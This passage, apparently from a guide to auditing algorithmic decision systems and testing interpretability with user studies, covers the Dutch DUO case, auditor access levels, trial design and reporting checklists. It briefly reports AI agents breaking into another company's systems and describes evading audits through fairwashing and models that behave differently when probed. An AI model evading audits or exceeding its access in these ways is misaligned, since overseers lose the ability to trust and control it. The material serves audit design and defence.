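The groups were bound to differ in risk, because the algorithm looked for such differences using the same three facts as the rule. The last column shows that the rule gave the highest risk ratings to groups with more students of non-European background. The table can't show whether those students broke the grant rules more often, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students and the researchers therefore compared risk ratings instead of confirmed cases.

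Algorithm Audit, the Dutch foundation behind this work, also examined how staff used the scores. An unofficial copy of its project page, *DUO CUB*, lists separate findings for the risk rule, the manual selection and the whole process. The rule was biased against students with a non-European migration background, and the manual selection reinforced the bias.

It matters which stage causes the disparity. Suppose the rule flags students in one group twice as often as others, and staff then select flagged students from that group for investigation 1.5 times as often as other flagged students. Students in that group are then three times as likely as others to be investigated. If the agency corrected only the rule, they would still be 1.5 times as likely.

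The rule had three inputs, yet its bias went unnoticed for more than ten years. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that investigators at first had to rely on surnames. After the national statistics agency supplied better data, the responsible minister wrote that the bias seemed "even more pronounced" than the government had thought. The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

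### What each kind of access allows

Data about the students was the main obstacle in the Dutch case, but auditors of more complicated systems also need to see inside them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, which for a pipeline could mean logs of the intermediate outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, and outside-the-box access covers information about its development and use.

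| Access | Tests it allows at the bank | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Change an application and compare the offers; compare groups | Which module caused a difference |
| Logs | Compare intermediate outputs with independent labels; rebuild past decisions | What would happen if a module's output changed |
| Code and weights | Trace values; replace outputs; test for leakage | Why the designers made their choices, or how officers use the advice |
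| The organisation's documents | Examine training data, earlier tests and the history of changes | Whether the running system matches the documents |

Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box information, but anyone who wants to trace a value needs it along with the weights.

Black-box access is a particular problem in auditing pipelines because, as Casper and colleagues point out, it stops auditors from studying components separately. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since the results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The two views are compatible because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. An auditor who has read every document about the four modules but never submitted an application still lacks the minimum needed for an informative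 audit.

A bank that wants to protect its model could let the auditor replace any intermediate output and rerun the later modules on the bank's computers. The auditor could then run intervention tests without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues propose a more powerful version, in which auditors can run almost any test remotely but can't copy the model. They also suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, and cite on-site inspections of nuclear facilities as a precedent.

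More access to a model helps with some audit questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, extra queries or a larger network reduced the error by up to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by at most 0.03.

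Access mattered much more when a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, networks that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they made, while those with full access averaged roughly 0.7. The models were tiny, with five inputs and artificial data, so the figures won't carry over to a hospital. The pattern is still plausible, because an auditor can see a gap between groups in the outputs but can't tell from a bare "yes" which input produced it.

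Automated auditors can also be too narrow. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of lie told by language models. When given the most data and access, the detectors scored 0.99 on that kind and averaged 0.67 on other kinds.

An auditor's conclusion should be no stronger than her access allows. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies a standard from the auditing profession, under which auditors without a minimum level of access can give only "limited" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them and can't detect whether its practice differs from its documents. The highest level requires continuous auditing and logs that reveal tampering.

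### Explanations made to deceive

The tests described so far mostly catch honest mistakes, but a company may also try to mislead its auditor. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They built a program that searches for short lists of rules that agree closely with an unfair model but are considerably less unfair. A company could publish such a list as the explanation of its model.

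Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men. The bank publishes rules that match the model's decisions for 180 of these 200 people. The other 20 are all women whom the model refuses and the rules would accept. The rules would therefore refuse 10 women and 10 men, which hides the whole gap even though they match 90% of the model's decisions. An auditor could expose the gap by measuring agreement separately for men (100%) and women (80%).

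Other kinds of explanation are vulnerable too. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) describes how researchers manipulated variants of LIME and SHAP to understate a model's unfairness. Because both methods rely on altered records that can look unrealistic, a dishonest developer could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but follows a harmless rule whenever a record looks artificial. A company that explains its model through examples can choose flattering ones.

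*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. Intervention tests are harder to game because they measure what the pipeline does. But a company could show the auditor a cleaner pipeline than the one its customers face. The auditor can check for this by rerunning past applications through the pipeline she was shown and comparing the results with the offers customers received.

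### Who appoints the auditor?

If a bank chooses its auditor, pays her and can replace her next year, she has a reason to test easy claims and set generous thresholds. The bank can also protect itself by limiting what she may investigate. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Their findings may still be right, but readers need to know these conditions to judge how complete the findings are.

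Financial auditing has faced the same conflict of interest for much longer. Casper and colleagues point to American law, which sets standards for auditors' independence and lets regulators enforce them. These rules limit the conflict but don't remove it, because listed companies still pay their own auditors.

Auditors with more access are often less independent. A bank's internal auditors are supposed to see everything they need, but they work for the bank. An outside auditor risks less by writing a critical report but usually sees much less. A regulator could get both independence and access by choosing an outside auditor, charging the bank for the work, and requiring the bank to give the auditor the same access as its internal auditors.

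The regulator would also have to require organisations to publish their audit reports. Holstege and colleagues note that organisations don't always have to disclose these reports, so a bank could commission three audits and show its customers only the most favourable one.

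## What user study would support the claim?

An audit can show that the nineteen overdrawn days lowered the baker's offer, but only a study with people can test whether a loan officer who sees that figure will catch more bad recommendations, or whether the baker will know what to contest.

A maker who calls a pipeline transparent could be making any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

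| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the parts | A demonstration | Whether the parts are true |
| The parts are faithful | Intervention tests and comparisons with independent labels | Whether anyone understands them |
| People understand the system | Users correctly predict its output, or what would change it | Whether they notice its errors |
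| People decide better | A randomised experiment that includes wrong recommendations | Whether the same happens at work |
| Real use brings benefits | A randomised or staged deployment | Whether the benefits survive an update or a move to another site |

A bank that has run only intervention tests can say that the reasons it displays are faithful, but not that they help users.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

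Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that an evaluation should match the claim it supports, and distinguish three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task or a shortened version of it, as when doctors diagnose patients. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that untrained people can do, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting a model's output, or working out what would have to change to get a different output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a formal property, such as the number of rules in a model.

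The baker's bank could count the facts on its screen, ask members of the public to predict an offer from those facts, or ask loan officers to decide on applications. Only the test with loan officers directly measures whether the screen improves lending decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend simplified tasks for general questions, such as which explanations people understand under time pressure. They recommend formal measures mainly when experiments with people have already validated the property being measured. So a developer who calls a model interpretable because it has only six rules is relying on earlier experiments showing that short lists of rules help people with a similar task.

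### Predicting the system is different from deciding with it

Researchers often ask people to predict a system's answer because it's easier than studying real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether both methods give the same results. Participants saw photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

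In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Deciding: share who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
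| Deciding: correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the prediction experiment would have found no difference in performance between the two kinds of explanation and expected people to trust the similar meals more. In the decision experiment, people trusted the list of ingredients more but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when making a decision.

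Asking people to talk while they work may distort the results too. When 11 people thought aloud as they decided, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. A study of 11 people, mostly graduate students, can't confirm this, but researchers can avoid the problem by interviewing participants after they finish deciding.

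Ratings of trust and ease of use are still worth collecting, since doctors may refuse to use a system they dislike.

### Five versions of one screen

Suppose a hospital has a pipeline that advises doctors whether to prescribe a blood thinner to patients with an irregular heartbeat. One module reads a patient's notes and lists facts such as age and earlier bleeding. Another estimates the patient's yearly risk of a stroke without the drug and of serious bleeding with it. A third applies the hospital's rule, which in this simplified example recommends the drug if the stroke risk is higher than the bleeding risk.

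To test whether the visible parts help, researchers randomly assign doctors to one of five groups. Every doctor gets the patient's notes and decides whether to prescribe.

| Group | What the doctor also sees | What this group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No support | Nothing | To show whether the system helps at all |
| Recommendation only | The advice | To separate the effect of the parts from that of the advice |
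| Visible parts | The advice, the facts and both risks | To show what seeing the parts adds |
| Visible parts with overrides | The same, plus the option to change a value and rerun the pipeline | To show what correcting the parts adds |
| Invented parts | The advice, plus plausible facts and risks that played no role in it | To show how much of the effect is reassurance |

The invented parts serve as a placebo. A separate program creates them by picking true facts from the notes that fit the recommendation and adding risk figures to match. If doctors who see the real parts reject more wrong advice than doctors who see the invented ones, the real parts give them useful information. If both groups are more confident than doctors who see only the recommendation but reject no more wrong advice, the parts are probably just reassuring.

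*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar control. Participants judged how large a model's error was, with or without a written explanation from a language model. Some of the explanations were written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with a matching one and 45.8% with a mismatched one. Matching explanations significantly raised confidence, and mismatched ones seemed to as well, though the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

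The accuracy result is less conclusive than it looks because the uncertainty range for the right explanation's effect includes accuracies from about 36% to 65%, so a useful benefit is still possible. Readers may also recognize an explanation written for another case because it mentions the wrong details, so the hospital's invented parts have to fit the patient.

Researchers should run all five versions on past cases, so that no patient receives treatment based on invented figures. They should warn the doctors beforehand that some information may be wrong, and explain the invented parts afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a comparison with explanations written by people, so the hospital could add a sixth group whose doctors get a short note from a senior colleague instead of the parts.

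### Plant errors in different modules

Whether the doctors can catch a mistake probably depends on which module it starts in, so the researchers introduce faults in all three modules and let the later modules run on the faulty values.

| Faulty module | Example | How a doctor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | It misses last year's stomach bleed | By comparing the listed facts with the notes |
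| Risk estimate | It puts the bleeding risk at 1% instead of 6% | By knowing that 1% is too low for this patient |
| Rule | It recommends the drug although the stroke risk is 2% and the bleeding risk is 6% | By comparing two numbers on the screen |

Showing users the pipeline's parts should help them most when a rule is faulty, because they can see the contradiction on the screen, and least when the risk estimate is faulty. A developer who planted only faulty rules could get an excellent result but learn little about the other two modules. Before the study, specialists should use the full notes to agree on the right decision for each case, and the researchers should drop any case on which the specialists can't agree.

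The study also needs many cases where the advice is right, because seeing the parts might make doctors reject good advice too. Suppose showing the parts raises the rate of correct decisions by 13 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the advice is right. In a study where 20% of the advice is wrong, showing the parts clearly improves decisions overall. But if only 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong at the hospital, it adds 20 × 0.13 = 2.6 correct decisions and loses 980 × 0.01 = 9.8. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the parts are worth showing only if more than about 7% of the advice is wrong.

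### How many doctors?

In the email experiment of Bogani and colleagues, accuracy on the model's mistakes was 55% without the concepts and 68% with them. Suppose the hospital wants to be able to detect an improvement of that size. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is

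n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.55, p₂ is 0.68, and p̄ is their average, 0.615. The two terms in the square brackets come to 1.349 and 0.573, so n is about 219.

This assumes that the judgements are independent. Two judgements by the same doctor aren't, because a careful doctor tends to be careful both times. If each doctor sees m faulty cases and the correlation between one doctor's judgements is ρ, then

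doctors per group = 219 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) ÷ m

If each doctor reviews two faulty cases and the correlation between results from the same doctor is 0.1, the study needs 219 × 1.1 ÷ 2, or about 121 doctors per group and 605 across all five groups.

Ignoring this correlation can make a result look more certain than it is. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment with the meals, explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%, which they report as significant (p = 0.02). They appear to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If each person's 24 answers had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.2. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation on wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because it compares each person with themselves. They also report that repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

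Few hospitals could recruit 605 doctors. Giving each doctor 40 cases, eight of them faulty, would reduce the number needed to 219 × 1.7 ÷ 8, or about 47 per group, though the doctors would need more time and might get tired. Each additional case helps less, and with a correlation of 0.1, the study would still need about 22 doctors per group no matter how many cases each one reviewed.

The figure of 121 is also optimistic because the improvement from 55% to 68% only just reached significance, and results like that tend to overstate the true effect. If the true improvement is from 55% to 63%, the study needs about 326 doctors per group. Confirming that the real parts do better than the invented ones would take even more, about 466 per group if the invented parts alone raised correct decisions to 61.5%.

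The hospital should also use dozens of faulty cases and give different doctors different ones. Bogani and colleagues drew the two misclassified emails that each participant saw from a pool of only six, so one unusually obvious mistake could have influenced the result.

### Applicants and auditors need their own tasks

An applicant's task is to find a fact worth contesting. Researchers could get permission from people with bank accounts to plant two errors in a bank's printout about them, then ask them to check it. Correcting the first error, such as nineteen overdrawn days instead of nine, would change the bank's offer, but correcting the second, an extra late payment, would not. Participants succeed if they choose to contest the first error. Using their own records lets them draw on what they know about their finances.

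The comparison group would receive only the offer and a standard list of reasons. Researchers should also record how many people give up and how many contest something that was correct, since a long printout could lead to either.

Researchers could ask auditors to find the faulty module in a series of pipelines, giving one group the final outputs and another the logs of every module, then measure how often they name the right module and how long they take. Some pipelines should have no fault, so that auditors can't succeed by always blaming a module. With four modules and the option of "no fault", random guesses would be right about 20% of the time. At least one pipeline should contain two modules whose errors cancel out, because an auditor who checks only the final recommendations would miss them.

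Auditors are scarce, but each could examine many pipelines. The study should report the auditors' results separately from the doctors', because an average of the two would describe neither group.

### Decide in advance and count everyone

Five groups allow ten comparisons between pairs. If none of the screens made any difference, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" result in more than a quarter of studies. To avoid picking out a lucky result, researchers should preregister the study by publishing their plan before they collect data. The hospital's plan might name correct decisions on faulty cases as the main outcome, and visible parts against the recommendation alone as the main comparison. If the comparison with invented parts is equally important, the researchers can test each comparison at 2.5%, which raises the number of doctors per group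 from 121 to about 146.

The main analysis should include all participants in their randomly assigned groups, even doctors who never use the overrides, because a hospital that installs the feature will have such users too. Researchers who want to exclude inattentive participants should check attention before assigning groups, so that the interface participants see can't affect who is excluded.

The participants should be doctors who make these decisions at work. Students can help find confusing labels in a pilot, but they may not know that an estimated 1% bleeding risk is too low. The sample should include both junior and senior doctors, because the parts might help one group and mislead the other.

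If half of the doctors are junior, detecting a 13-point difference in benefit between juniors and seniors takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting a 13-point benefit overall, or about 480 per group. With a smaller study, researchers can still report the results for each group with their uncertainty, but they can't conclude that nobody was harmed. They also need to plant comparable faults in the records of different kinds of patients, since doctors might be slower to question bad advice about some of them.

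### From past cases to real patients

Doctors in a study know that someone is watching them, and they don't have a ward to run at the same time. Before the pipeline affects patients, the hospital can run it on live cases in a silent trial, or shadow mode, where staff don't see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. Over six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared its hidden predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

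A silent trial can measure how often each module fails, which the hospital needs to know to tell whether more than 7% of the advice is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review, adds that this stage should measure how often data are missing and how often the model is given patients it can't handle. A silent trial can't show whether making the modules visible helps doctors, because nobody sees them during the trial.

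Even in a silent trial, it can be hard to tell which predictions were right. *The silent trial* describes a model for a kidney condition in which the outcome was whether the patient had surgery. As the paper acknowledges, that depends partly on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgement, so a correct prediction could count as an error if the surgeon decided differently. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidance for running them in healthcare.

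The next stage is a small live study, where a few doctors use the system under close supervision and researchers look for safety problems. If that goes well, the hospital can run a randomised trial. The trial should compare the recommendation alone with the recommendation plus visible parts. It should leave out the planted errors and the invented parts because they could harm real patients.

It's better to randomise doctors or whole wards than individual patients. A doctor who sees the parts for one patient may learn that the reading module often misses old bleeds, and use that knowledge for the next patient, even if the screen then shows only the advice. If the hospital wants every ward to have the parts eventually, it can introduce them ward by ward in random order and compare wards that have them with wards still waiting. The analysis then has to allow for other changes over time, such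 as a new treatment guideline.

The laboratory study is still needed even with a live trial. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a live trial would need about 12,000 decisions per group to collect the 241 judgements of wrong recommendations per group that the earlier calculation requires. The live trial can instead measure strokes, serious bleeds and the time doctors spend on each decision, which the laboratory study can't.

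### What the reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers have to report when they publish a study. *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline for small live studies. Researchers following it should report, among other things, how often users departed from the system's advice and why, what errors occurred, and any changes to the system during the study.

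The DECIDE-AI checklist has no item on interpretability or users' trust because its expert panel found no generally accepted way to measure either. A study could therefore follow the whole checklist and still provide no evidence that a pipeline's visible parts help anyone.

Randomised trials of AI interventions have their own reporting guideline, CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. It adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist, including the version of the algorithm, how people interacted with it and an analysis of its errors. A companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before a trial.

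*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the general checklist for trial reports, and *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) has updated the one for trial plans. The changes include a new section on open science and more emphasis on harms, according to *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* (Moher, Boutron and colleagues). CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 edition of CONSORT, so researchers planning a trial now need to consult both CONSORT-AI and the 2025 statement. For studies of language models, there is also *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026).

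Many researchers don't fully follow the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all of which tested language models. Only 23.0% fully reported the system's version, 33.8% the interaction between people and the system, and 36.5% its errors. A report that named the version but didn't say whether it had changed during the trial would fail this strict standard. Ko and colleagues also point out that CONSORT-AI doesn't cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. In a pipeline of agents, those instructions largely define what each module is, so readers can't tell what the researchers tested if a report omits them.

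### Are trials too slow for systems that keep changing?

A large trial can take two years, and by then the hospital may have replaced half of the modules. This is much less of a problem for the laboratory study, which would take weeks or months even with doctors as participants. Buçinca and colleagues paid their participants $5 for a decision task that took ten minutes on average. At that rate, 605 members of the public would cost about $3,000, though doctors would cost far more.

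A new user study makes sense when an update changes what doctors see, what a label means or which errors are common. If engineers retrain the reading module and it still produces the same list of facts, they can repeat the technical tests and keep the earlier evidence about how doctors use the list. The hospital should write down the conditions for a new study before the first update, when nobody yet has a reason to call a change minor.

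A large accuracy improvement also matters, even if the screen stays the same. If an update cuts the share of wrong advice from 10% to 3%, the parts could go from useful to harmful in the earlier calculation, because doctors would have fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject by mistake.

The hospital can also build updates into its evaluation. It could give each new version to a random half of the wards a month before the others, or ask every doctor to judge a few past cases with planted errors each month. Either would show fairly quickly if doctors had become much worse at catching mistakes, though one month of data would not be enough to detect a small change.

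Some pipelines may change so much every month that no earlier result applies. Their developers can still show that the parts are visible and retest faithfulness after each update. But they can't claim that the parts improve decisions, because they have no evidence of this for the version doctors are using.
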